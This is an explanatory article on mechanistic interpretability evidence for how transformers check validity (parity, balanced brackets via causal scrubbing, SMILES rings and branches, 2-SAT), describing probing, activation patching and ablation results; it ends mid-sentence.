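# How language models check whether a string is valid: the mechanistic evidence for piecewise aggregation

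## The question, the five candidate mechanisms and the tools for telling them apart

Language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and nearly all of them use the transformer architecture. People often ask them questions with exact answers, such as whether a string obeys a rule. In a *verification task*, the model receives a string and returns one of two verdicts, such as valid or invalid, and an exact rule determines which verdict is correct.

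The string (()()) is balanced because each opening bracket pairs with a closing bracket after it, while (()))( is not balanced, although it also has three opening and three closing brackets. A bit string passes a parity check if it has an even number of 1s, so 1001 passes and 1011 fails. An addition is valid if the sum is correct, so 23 + 45 = 68 is valid and 23 + 45 = 78 is not.

A correct verdict is weak evidence of how the network reached it. A programmer would probably solve all of these tasks piecewise, working out something about part of the string, such as how many brackets are open after the fourth character, and carrying it forward. A *partial result* is a value that the model computes from a substring or subset of the string, stores internally and uses to reach the verdict. Whether transformers use partial results is a question for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work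 out from a trained network's internal activity which algorithm it runs. The question is difficult because several quite different algorithms fit the description "combines partial results".

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer first splits the string into *tokens*. A token is a word or part of a word in a general language model, and usually a single bracket or bit in a model that learns only one small task. Each token is assigned a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the small language model GPT-2). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

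Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it. This vector, called the *residual stream*, is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so layer 9 can use a partial result from layer 3.

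Every layer has two main parts. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer) transforms the vector at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. *Attention* moves information between positions. At its core it is a weighted sum, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. For position i,

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a linear function of the vector at position j, and αᵢⱼ is the weight that position j receives. The weight depends on how well a "query" vector from position i matches a "key" vector from position j. A normalising step makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one, so the result is a weighted average. If one weight is close to one, attention in effect copies from a single position; if all the weights are equal, it takes the mean. A layer runs several of these operations side by side, each with its own weights, and each one is an *attention head*.

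Causal attention restricts the sum to positions up to and including i, whereas bidirectional attention sums over all positions. GPT-2 and other models that generate text are causal, while BERT, an older model that researchers often adapt for classification, is bidirectional. The *readout position* is the position from which we read the verdict on the whole string. In a causal model, the vector at the fourth token can depend only on the first four tokens, so the readout position must be the string's last token or a later position. In a bidirectional model it can be anywhere, and is often a special token added for this purpose.

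Attention in a given layer can use only what lower layers have written, so steps that depend on one another need successive layers. Independent steps at different positions can happen in the same layer.

### Giving the claim of aggregation some content

Attention mixes tokens in every transformer, whatever the task, even in a model whose verdicts were random. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from the premise that transformers aggregate their input through attention, and Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, observe that the mixing increases from layer to layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that in the first three layers, each position's own token always contributed most to the vector there. In later layers, another token contributed more at a growing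 share of positions, reaching 18% in the sixth layer and 30% in the last two.

The statement that a model aggregates tokens before reaching a verdict is true but almost uninformative. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) makes the general point that a hypothesis with no internal structure "has no content" and fits any network trivially. To be falsifiable, a claim of aggregation must specify a value, the substring or set of tokens it summarises, and where the network holds it. The claim must also predict what the verdict becomes when an experimenter changes only that value.

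Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this requirement into a procedure and illustrated it with addition. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone conjectures that it adds the first two, stores their sum at location L, and then adds the third. The experimenter runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and saves the activity at L, then pastes that activity in at L while running the network on 1, 2, 3, which normally gives 6. If the conjecture is right, the output is now 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A single success could be luck, so the prediction has to hold across many pairs of inputs.

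Pîslar and colleagues ran a test of this type on GPT-2 small, which they trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. At each layer, they searched for a 256-dimensional part of the residual stream that behaved like one of the numbers, or like the sum of two of them. Their score was the share of swaps that produced the predicted output. Up to layer 4 the search could locate each number separately, and at layer 11 it could locate only the complete total. In between, the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other pairs, probably because causal attention gives the second number's position access to the first number but not the third. No partial sum was more than partly accurate, and the researchers conclude that at these layers the model represents different quantities for different inputs. The hypothesis that some part of the stream carries the total scored perfectly at every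 layer, including early ones where no addition had yet taken place. Its perfect score is weak evidence about how the model adds, because the hypothesis includes no intermediate steps that the test could contradict. The experiment also suggests that piecewise aggregation may be a matter of degree.

### Five mechanisms, and holistic judgement

If a bit string is valid when it has an even number of 1s, then 10110100 is valid because it has four. A causal model can give this verdict at position 8, the last bit, and at least four mechanisms would produce it.

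With a *running state*, the model keeps a summary of everything it has read so far and updates it at each token. For parity, the summary is a single bit that flips at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes how this would work inside a transformer. Each position keeps its own token until the position to its left has an up-to-date summary, then combines the two one layer later. Each additional token therefore requires one more layer, so a twelve-layer model that strictly followed this procedure would run out of layers after thirteen tokens.

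In *pooling*, attention collects information from many tokens at once, as an average, a total or a set of retrieved items. Position 8 could give equal weight to all eight bits, whatever their order, and so obtain the proportion of 1s, which is one half. To decide whether the string is valid, the MLP then needs the length as well as the proportion, because half of eight is four, which is even, but half of six is three, which is odd.

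A model that relies on *local checks* tests separate parts of the string at their own positions and then combines the results. Parity is a poor fit for this mechanism because no part of a bit string can violate it alone. The model could still check at every second position whether the pair ending there has an odd number of 1s, then combine the four results at position 8. Local checks are better suited to rules that every part must satisfy. If the rule forbade two adjacent 1s, position 4 could detect a violation from bits 3 and 4, and position 8 would only need to retrieve that one result.

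*Tree composition* merges neighbouring stretches of the string, roughly doubling the length covered with each layer. In the version Li and colleagues describe, position 8 covers bits 7 and 8 after the first layer and bits 5 to 8 after the second. The third layer combines this with the result for bits 1 to 4 from position 4, so position 8 then covers all eight bits. A string of a hundred tokens takes seven layers, compared with ninety-nine for the strict running state.

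For 10110100 the four mechanisms store the following.

| Mechanism | Values stored on the way | Where, and after which layer | Verdict ready at position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running state | Parity of each prefix: odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even, even, even | Position 1 from the start, then one position further per layer | After layer 7 |
| Pooling | Proportion of 1s: 4/8 | Position 8, within layer 1 | After layer 1 |
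| Local checks | Parity of each pair: odd, even, odd, even | Positions 2, 4, 6 and 8, after layer 1 | After layer 2 |
| Tree composition | Parity of each pair, as above; then of each half: odd, odd | Positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 after layer 1; positions 4 and 8 after layer 2 | After layer 3 |

These descriptions are idealised, and telling the mechanisms apart in practice takes some care. Pooling and local checks both end with attention gathering information from many positions, but they differ in whether those positions hold raw tokens or finished outcomes at that point. Local checks and tree composition store the same values after layer 1, and they would be identical on a string of only four bits.

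One quantity can also fit two mechanisms. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that the nesting depth of a bracket string follows a running-state rule that adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. But the depth also equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and a model can get those counts by pooling. Finding the depth inside a model therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced it. A single model can combine mechanisms, too. Li and colleagues trained models to track the order of shuffled objects. Some of these models used early attention heads, in a way that resembles pooling, to get one property of the final order, and used tree composition to get the rest.

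A sum better illustrates *surface comparison*, in which the model checks whether two written items match without recomputing what they should be. Consider the text "23 + 45 = 68, so the total is 68". Attention copies the first 68 from the residual stream at its own position to the position of the second, where an MLP can detect whether the two match. A model that works this way correctly rejects the text if only the final number is changed to 78, but accepts it if both are changed, because it never adds 23 and 45. A model that redid the addition would represent 68 even when both numbers had been changed, so experimenters can look for a representation of a number that is no longer in the text.

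The alternative to all five is *holistic judgement*, in which the model reaches a verdict from the whole string without using partial results tied to identifiable parts of it. A network that had memorised the verdict for each of the 256 possible eight-bit strings might work this way. If so, it would have no internal value for the first half of the string that an experimenter could swap with predictable effects. The hypothesis is hard to support because it mostly claims that something is absent. A search for partial results can fail because there are none, or because the experimenter looked at the wrong layer, position or quantity. A failed search is stronger evidence if the same method has found partial results in a model known to have them.

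### Probing, activation patching and ablation

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a model's internal activations. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that researchers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations at some layer, train the classifier to predict the labels from those activations, and test it on unseen examples. Jiang did this with small four-layer transformers that had learned to report nesting depth. The probe was linear, so it could only compute a weighted sum of the activations, and it predicted the depth from the first layer's output with an accuracy of 1.000.

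The result shows that the information is present, but not whether any later layer uses it. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe succeeds on information that, by design, has no influence on the output. Millière also raises the possibility that the probe itself computes the answer. A sufficiently powerful probe with access to all eight bits could compute their parity even if the model never had. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by running a control with randomly shuffled labels. If the probe still scores well, it is memorising examples, and its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

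*Activation patching* replaces internal activations with those from another input, to see whether the output changes. The swap of 1 + 2 for 4 + 5 was an example. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives another from factual recall. A language model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the output of one MLP, then runs the Colosseum prompt with that MLP's output replaced by the saved one, and measures how far the model's preference moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every layer shows where the landmark's identity affects the answer. The choice of prompts limits what patching can reveal. Because both prompts are English sentences about a location, the swap cannot show where the model handles the language of the prompt. Testing that would require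 an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the second prompt.

Patching shows causal use, and it can separate mechanisms that agree on every verdict. Go back to 10110100 and overwrite position 4, after layer 2, with the activations that 00110100 produces there. The two strings differ only in their first bit. Under tree composition, position 4 now holds "even" for the first half where it held "odd", and the verdict flips to invalid. The other three mechanisms predict no change:

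- With a running state, position 4 still holds only its own token at that depth, and the token is 1 in both strings.
- With local checks it holds the parity of bits 3 and 4, which is also the same in both.
- With pooling, position 8 has already collected what it needs.

Real models are messier than this. Patching only a few directions within a vector can mislead, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains why.

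The direction of the patch also matters. Pasting activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the original behaviour, while pasting corrupted activations into an intact run tests whether the intact ones are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, a model might accept a string only if two local checks both pass. If the corrupted string fails both, restoring one check leaves the verdict at invalid, even though that check is part of the mechanism. Corrupting one check in a valid string, however, changes the verdict to invalid. An experimenter who only tried to restore verdicts, one component at a time, would miss both checks.

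*Ablation* removes or neutralises a component or direction to see whether the output suffers. The simplest form overwrites an activation with zeros. Another overwrites it with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for the network. One can also delete a single direction and leave the rest of the vector alone. If w is the direction that a probe uses, scaled to length one, then Jiang replaces each vector h by

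h′ = h − (h · w) w

so that nothing of h remains along w. On the bracket task this cost close to a third of the accuracy.

A drop of that size is evidence that the model depends on what the experimenter removed, but it is less clear how the model uses it. Ablating an attention head disturbs everything the head supplies, so a parity model might fail because the head provided the length of the string rather than a partial result. The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, because other heads sometimes take over the missing function, and Jiang found that a newly trained probe could still read the target quantity after the deletion.

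Because of these gaps, Millière asks for more than one kind of evidence before concluding that a model represents a feature. A probe should be able to read the feature, erasing it should damage performance, and moving the activations towards the correct value should repair some of the model's mistakes. He cites a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues did the last of these with an LSTM, an older type of network built to keep a running state. They trained a probe to read whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. When the network was about to choose the wrong verb form, they adjusted its activations to bring the probe's reading closer to the truth, and its choice of verb improved.

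## Balanced brackets: proportions over suffixes and a test at every position

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an unusually thorough attempt to explain how a transformer carries out a verification task. Its 2022 *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test explanations of neural networks, and Redwood applied it to a small transformer that classifies bracket strings as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and its attention is bidirectional. It was trained on 100,000 labelled strings of up to 40 brackets, and its output is read at a special token in front of the first bracket.

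The model classifies random strings correctly 99.99% of the time. Random strings of even length made up about 92% of the training data, and the rest included tricky strings chosen because other models had misclassified them. The model performs poorly on the tricky strings, so the researchers tried to explain only its behaviour on random ones.

### From shares of open brackets to a verdict

A person might check a string by counting from right to left, adding one for every closing bracket and subtracting one for every opening bracket. The string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. A three-layer transformer is too shallow to update this count strictly one bracket at a time, which would take 39 layers for 40 brackets. Three layers would also be too few for combining brackets pairwise in a tree, since they would cover only eight brackets.

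Redwood Research proposed that the model instead gets the same information by pooling, in its first layer. The researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 0.0 is the first head in the first layer and head 2.1 is the second head in the third. At each position i, head 0.0 spreads its attention roughly evenly over the bracket at i and all the brackets to its right. Let pᵢ be the share of opening brackets in that suffix. Then pᵢ of the attention falls on opening brackets and the remaining 1 − pᵢ on closing ones, and the head's output is approximately

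pᵢ·o + (1 − pᵢ)·c

where o is the vector that the head writes for an opening bracket and c the vector for a closing one. The two vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is −0.995, where −1 would be exact), so the output is close to a single number along a single direction:

(2pᵢ − 1)·(o − c)/2

The number 2pᵢ − 1 is positive if most brackets in the suffix are opening, negative if most are closing, and zero if there are equally many of each.

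The share can replace the count because one determines the other. If the suffix has m brackets and the count from the right stands at dᵢ, then pᵢ = 1/2 − dᵢ/(2m). The count is below zero exactly when the share is above one half, and it is zero exactly when the share is one half. A string is therefore balanced if it passes two tests. In the *equal-count test*, the share for the whole string, p₁, must be exactly one half. In the *positional test*, which the researchers call the horizon test, no suffix may have an open share above one half. (One sentence in their write-up has the positional test fail when a share is below one half. This must be a slip, because every balanced string ends in a closing bracket, and the suffix consisting of that bracket alone has a share of zero.)

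Here are all the shares for a balanced string, (()()), and an unbalanced one,)(.

| Suffix starts at | Suffix of (()()) | Open share | Suffix of)( | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 6 | ) | 0/1 | – | – |
| Position 5 | )) | 0/2 | – | – |
| Position 4 |) | 1/3 | ( | 1/1, fails |
| Position 3 | )()) | 1/4 | )( | 1/2 |
| Position 2 |()) | 2/5 | ))( | 1/3 |
| Position 1 | (()()) | 3/6 |)( | 2/4 |

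Half of the brackets in `(()())` are opening brackets, and no suffix has a larger share, so the string passes both tests. Half of the brackets in `())(` are also opening brackets, but the last one is never closed. The suffix starting at position 4 contains only that bracket, so its share is 1 and the string fails the positional test there and nowhere else.

The averaging is cleanest at opening brackets, where the attention weights do not depend on which of the other brackets open and which close. This is enough for the positional test because, counting from the right, the share of opening brackets can first rise above one half only at an opening bracket.

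In the rest of the proposed algorithm, the MLPs in the first two layers convert each share into a pass or a fail at its own position. At position 1, they also compute the equal-count test, combined with a check that the first bracket is an opening one. The model seems to make this check even though any string that starts with a closing bracket already fails one of the other tests. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the combined result from position 1 to the readout position. Across all positions, head 2.1 concentrates its attention on those that failed the positional test, and from these it writes evidence that the string is unbalanced.

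In the terms of the first section, the model uses pooling followed by local checks. Head 0.0 pools raw tokens into one partial result per suffix, the MLPs test each one separately, and head 2.1 combines the outcomes. Rejecting the string `())(` requires every step. It has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket, so heads 1.0 and 2.0 should not flag it, and the model has to rely on head 2.1.

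### Testing the explanation by resampling

Much of this account came from looking at what heads attend to and what they write, but *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues that attention patterns on bracket languages can mislead. In causal scrubbing, which is a stricter test, Redwood Research treats an explanation as a claim about which activations could be swapped for others without changing the model's behaviour. If a head carries only the result of the equal-count test, swapping its output on one string for its output on any other string with the same result should leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

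Suppose the explanation is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 output the result of the equal-count test, head 2.1 outputs the result of the positional test, and no other direct contribution to the verdict matters. For the reference string `(()())`, the procedure replaces the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 with their outputs on randomly chosen strings that also pass the equal-count test, such as `)(`. It replaces the output of head 2.1 with its output on a string that passes the positional test, such as `))`, which has too many closing brackets but no suffix with more opening than closing brackets. All other direct inputs to the verdict come from a string chosen without restriction. If the explanation is right, the verdict should still be "balanced", even when all the replacement strings are unbalanced.

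The researchers did this for 2,000 reference strings per explanation and measured the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct verdict. They then rescaled it:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss after scrubbing − loss of the intact model) / loss with shuffled outputs

The intact model has a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling its outputs randomly across strings raises the loss to 4.30, which corresponds to 0% recovered.

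Even the claim that the model's output encodes whether the string is balanced scores 100%, because it allows swaps only between strings with the same verdict. As with the total in the addition experiment by Pîslar and colleagues, a high score is informative only if the explanation includes intermediate steps.

The explanation above, with three heads and two tests, recovered 88% of the loss. The scrubbed model was biased toward answering "unbalanced", with a loss of 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The cause was strings like )((), which have equal counts but start with a closing bracket. The explanation allowed these as replacements for heads 1.0 and 2.0 when the reference string was balanced, but the heads treat them as unbalanced. Adding the first-bracket check raised the score to 93% and halved the loss on balanced strings to 0.65. The researchers point out that they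 could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing, since a nearly correct feature can score almost as well as the correct one.

Recovery fell from 93% to 88% when the researchers made the explanation more specific by adding that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the equal-count result from head 0.0 at position 1. As a control, they fed these paths head 0.0's output on an unrelated string, and recovery was still 84%. Head 0.0 therefore matters here, but a four-point gap is modest support for the claim that it supplies the count. Replacing only the part of its output that the formula for pᵢ predicts, while letting the rest vary freely, again recovered 88%. This supports the formula but does not independently test whether pᵢ is the right quantity.

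The positional test matters most for the question of piecewise aggregation because it is where the model would combine many partial results. The researchers assembled the input to head 2.1 position by position, taking each position from a different string that agreed with the reference string only on whether that position passed. Recovery fell to 77%. This experiment is harsh because a string can have 40 positions, and one false alarm is enough for head 2.1 to signal that the string is unbalanced. The errors are consistent with this, since the loss on balanced strings was 3.61, which accounts for nearly all of the total.

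Some of the false alarms arose because head 0.0 does not average over suffixes alone. It gives a fraction b of its attention to the brackets before position i, where b depends on the position and on the length of the string. An adjusted share describes the result better:

adjusted share = b × (open share before i) + (1 − b) × (open share from i onwards)

The adjusted share gives the same result as the original one on every string that passes the equal-count test. In such a string, the overall share is exactly one half, so if the share before position i is above one half, the share from i onwards is below it, and vice versa. Head 0.0 gives extra weight to the suffix, so the adjusted share falls on the same side of one half as the suffix's share. The adjusted and original shares can disagree on strings with unequal counts, but the equal-count test rejects those strings. Using the adjusted share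 raised recovery from 77% to 84%.

Putting the detailed accounts of both tests together, the researchers recovered 72%.

| Explanation tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry equal count, head 2.1 the positional test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, with the first-bracket check added | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also read head 0.0 at position 1 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
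| Head 2.1 reads a separate result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with the adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Detailed accounts of both tests combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Outputs shuffled across strings | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

In two further variants, the researchers split the input at each position into separate terms and drew each term from a different string. This should have made the test harder, but recovery rose from 77% to as much as 84% because mixing the terms diluted the stray signals that cause false alarms. The researchers did not count this as a real improvement. They suggest letting an adversary choose which terms to sample together, provided the explanation permits it.

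### Is 72% a good score?

One of the researchers later pointed out in a comment that the combined explanation does worse than a constant guess. About 26% of the strings in the data are balanced, and a model that always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of about 0.57 (using natural logarithms), well below 1.22. On the loss-recovered scale, it would score about 87%. The 93% explanation clearly beats that, the 88% explanations roughly match it, and the position-by-position ones fall below it.

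Even a poor explanation appears to recover a lot of the loss on this scale because the intact model is extremely confident. When its outputs are shuffled, they are wrong on 39% of strings, and the loss on each of those strings is about 11, which puts the baseline at 4.30.

In the same comment, the researcher argued that the explanation was still quite meaningful. A scrubbed model inherits the original's confidence, so its occasional mistakes add a great deal to its loss, whereas a constant guess is never confident and avoids this penalty. The researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs to match its actual reliability would bring its loss well below that of a constant guess, but did not report having tried it. The researcher also conceded that the write-up should have included the comparison. Another commenter replied that, without very extensive justification, outsiders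 have no reason to care about scores worse than that of a constant guess.

The accuracies support the explanation. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right for 74% of strings, while the combined explanation preserves the correct verdict for 82%. The version that assembles head 2.1's input position by position, with the adjusted share, preserves it for 88%. The activations used in these tests came from many unrelated strings that agreed on little besides the proposed partial results, so those results must carry much of the information the model uses. But the intact model is right almost every time, and the explanation doesn't account for the remaining gap.

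Part of that gap was visible before any scrubbing. The researchers had plotted how much heads 2.0 and 2.1 each pushed the verdict towards "balanced" or "unbalanced" for a sample of strings. If each head performed only its own test, the strings should have fallen into four clusters, one for each combination of passes and failures. Balanced strings behaved as predicted, and so did strings that failed only the test at position 1. But head 2.0 pushed about half of the strings that failed only the positional test towards "unbalanced", when it should have treated them all as balanced. Head 2.1 also missed some strings that failed both tests.

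The adjusted share accounts for many of the strings that head 2.1 failed to flag. In )))))))( the final bracket is a suffix with an open share of 1, but if 60% of head 0.0's attention at that position goes to the seven closing brackets before it, the adjusted share is only 0.4 and head 2.1 does not flag the string. Head 2.0 can still reject it because the counts are unequal. It is less clear why head 2.0 catches violations that it should not be able to detect. The researchers had preliminary evidence that head 1.1 detects some positional failures and copies that information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. Their combined explanation treats this route as irrelevant, which probably lowered its score. The model therefore does use both tests, but they are not divided between separate heads as neatly as in the diagram of the algorithm.

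The use of random strings also limits the evidence for the positional test. Few random strings have equal counts but fail the positional test, and these are the strings whose classification depends on it. *Patterning* (2026) leaves such strings out of its training set, which contains strings of up to 40 brackets that are either properly nested or have unequal counts. A model can get a perfect training score by checking the nesting or just by comparing the counts, so only held-out strings like `)(` show which algorithm it learned. An explanation of one trained classifier may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture and an equally good training score.

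### Exact histories and stacks in models that continue bracket strings

Head 0.0 reduces each suffix to a single number. Other models trained on brackets need not compress their input this much. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained a six-layer causal transformer to predict the next token in sequences of 192 tokens. Most of the tokens were random background symbols, with the 20 brackets of a balanced string scattered among them in order. A sequence might begin `3 0 ( 5 ( 1 1 )`.

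The natural compact summary of such a string is the number of brackets still open. Yan and colleagues found that this count explained 16% of the variation between residual stream vectors in the first layer and at most 42% in any layer, while the exact sequence of brackets so far explained about 97%. If the model had reduced the history to the count, two prefixes with the same count would have left nearly the same vector.

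The exact sequence determines the count, so it had to explain at least as much. But the size of the difference shows that the model keeps the order of the earlier brackets as well as their balance. A probe gave the same result. After seven brackets there are 35 possible prefixes but only four possible counts (1, 3, 5 and 7), and the probe identified the exact prefix with 98.6% accuracy. It projected each vector onto two dimensions and then applied a small nonlinear classifier. The prefixes already formed separate clusters in those two dimensions, so the classifier had little left to compute.

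This result is compatible with the account of the bracket classifier because the two models learned different tasks. The model that Yan and colleagues studied predicts tokens and never has to judge whether a string is valid. Its training strings also came from a finite set. Once a model has learned which strings occur, the exact prefix helps it identify the current string and predict the next bracket, but this information doesn't help a verifier. Jiang's models had learned to report the nesting depth, and a linear probe could read that depth perfectly. What a model stores about a bracket string seems to depend on what it was trained to do.

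The evidence about prefixes is also weaker than causal scrubbing because it consists of explained variance and probe accuracy, which don't show what the model uses. A count that explains only 42% of the variance could still be the only information the later layers use. These measurements also don't identify the mechanism, since either a running state or pooling could produce such results.

Strings with more than one type of bracket require more than a count. In ([)] both types have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and neither ever closes more often than it has opened, but the string is wrong because the round bracket closes inside the square pair. A program would handle this with a stack, a list from which it always removes the most recently added item. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) looked for a stack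 in a much larger model that had to supply the correct closing bracket. The researchers ablated each of its 144 heads and MLPs, found 26 that mattered, and assigned them to stages. Components in layers 1 to 5 update the stack, heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 read from it which type of bracket must close next, and later MLPs turn this into the predicted token.

They also located 24 dimensions that encode whether each slot in the stack holds a bracket and, if so, which type. Removing these dimensions from the outputs of the components that write them lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good causal evidence that the model relies on a stored partial result. That result contains the information a running state would hold, but the ablation does not show how the model builds it. The three attention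 heads involved in updating the stack might gather earlier brackets several at a time. The procedure is also far from reliable, since the intact model's accuracy is only 61.4%.

### Rings and branches in chemical strings

Chemists often write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES. Round brackets enclose side branches, as in CC(C)C, where the bracketed carbon atom branches off a chain of three. Digits mark rings, as in C1CCCCC1, where the two 1s mark the first and last carbon atoms, which bond to close a ring of six. In a valid string, every bracket and every ring digit has a partner.

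Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained a causal transformer with 25 million parameters on about 300 million molecules and searched for heads that do this matching. The model generates molecules rather than classifying them, so the share of its strings that are valid shows how well it has learned the rules. For each head, the researchers measured how much of its attention goes to the correct opening token when the model reaches the closing one. They also ablated each head and measured how far the model's preference for the correct token dropped, compared with the drop for control tokens, and what percentage of 10,000 generated molecules were still valid. The intact model's molecules are close to 100% valid.

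| Head | Attention to the matching opener | Drop in preference for the correct token | Valid molecules after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2H7, rings | 30.7% | 0.51 | 79.6% |
| L1H2, rings | 3.3% | 4.98 | 25.4% |
| L2H3, branches | 49.0% | 0.58 | 63.7% |
| Ten random heads, ablated one at a time | – | – | 90.3% on average |

Head L2H3 gives almost half of its attention to the bracket that opened the current branch, and removing it makes many more molecules invalid. Retrieving one earlier token is a simple form of pooling. For rings, removing head L1H2 makes most of the output invalid, although this head hardly attends to opening digits. Head L2H7 does attend to the opening digit, but removing it lowers validity by only about eleven points more than removing a random head.

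L1H2 is in an earlier layer than the other ring head, L2H7, so when the model chooses a token, L1H2 cannot act on the digit that L2H7 finds. Varadi and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that L1H2 follows some heuristic of its own while the later heads keep track of open rings.

These ablations show that the heads are important for writing valid molecules, but they are weaker evidence that the heads matter because they match openers with closers. A molecule can be invalid for reasons unrelated to brackets and rings, such as an atom with too many bonds, so a fall in validity does not identify which rule broke. The drop in preference is more specific, because the researchers measured it at the closing tokens. The random heads are also an imperfect comparison for L1H2, because they came from any layer after the first, and damage to an early head has more layers in which to spread.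 The published evidence for these heads rests on attention and ablation. A patching experiment could test the matching explanation more directly by changing which opening token a head retrieves and checking whether the model then closes a different ring or branch.

The same study includes a more direct intervention on a related partial result, the number of bonds an atom can still form. A linear probe read this number from the residual stream with 99.08% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream where the model was about to choose a bond shifted probability from single bonds to double and triple ones, and larger additions shifted more. The bond the model chose rarely changed, however, so the stored number influences the decision but doesn't determine it alone.

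Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, examined MolFormer, a bidirectional model that reads molecules rather than generating them. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features. One feature in layer 6 responds to the brackets that close branches. Its activity fades steadily from the start of the string to the end, so it seems to reflect a closing bracket's position in the string rather than its nesting depth.

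One feature in the last layer becomes more active when the researchers corrupt a string, which would fit a feature that stores the model's judgment of validity. But it also becomes more active when they rewrite a molecule in an unusual but valid way. Kenneth and colleagues suggest that it may detect both validity and conformity to the standard form. The model saw each molecule only in its standard form during training, and unusual spellings disturbed its internal representations more than errors did, so the feature could be responding to unfamiliar strings in general. The researchers did not ablate it, so whether the model uses it is unknown.

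## Satisfiable formulas and valid arguments: parsing the parts before the verdict

A bracket string is unbalanced if a single suffix fails, so a model can test each position separately and then look for failures. In other tasks, such as *2-SAT*, every part of the string is acceptable by itself and only the combination can be wrong. The input to 2-SAT is a formula made of clauses, each joining two literals with "or". A literal is a variable, such as A, or its negation, not A. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

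These two formulas differ in only one literal:

1. (A or A) (not A or B) (A or not B)
2. (A or A) (not A or B) (not A or not B)

| A | B | False clauses in formula 1 | False clauses in formula 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | none | third |
| true | false | second | second |
| false | true | first and third | first |
| false | false | first | first |

Formula 1 is satisfiable because all its clauses are true when A and B are both true. Formula 2 is unsatisfiable, although any two of its clauses can be true together. (The repeated A is there because the example is so short. A clause about two different variables rules out only a quarter of the assignments, so three such clauses can never rule out all of them.)

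### A transformer that tries every assignment

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a small causal transformer to decide 2-SAT. Their dataset contained two million random formulas, half of them satisfiable, each with ten clauses and up to five variables. The model has two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second. Each clause takes up four tokens (an opening bracket, two literals and a closing bracket), and the model gives its verdict at a colon after the last clause. It gave the correct verdict on 99.76% of the test formulas.

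The first block works on each clause separately. At a clause's second literal, attention goes mainly to that literal and the one before it. The researchers calculated from the model's weights that this position gives most of its attention to its own clause, whatever the rest of the formula contains. The first clause is a partial exception, but the remaining attention can only go to the opening bracket, which carries no information. The block therefore leaves ten partial results in the residual stream, one per clause.

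In the second block, the four heads at the colon collect these ten results. Their output pushes the verdict towards "unsatisfiable" by a fairly constant amount, so the model can answer "satisfiable" only if the MLP at the colon pushes the other way. Only 34 of that MLP's 512 hidden neurons noticeably affect the verdict, and all 34 push towards "satisfiable".

Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and each of the 34 neurons tends to respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Neuron 41, for example, is active on average when setting all five variables to false makes the formula true. A strong response from any one neuron is enough for the model to classify the formula as satisfiable. The model in effect fills in a truth table and checks whether any row is true.

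A single neuron can test an assignment against all ten clauses because of the way attention combines them. If each kind of clause k has a fixed vector, the input to neuron n is

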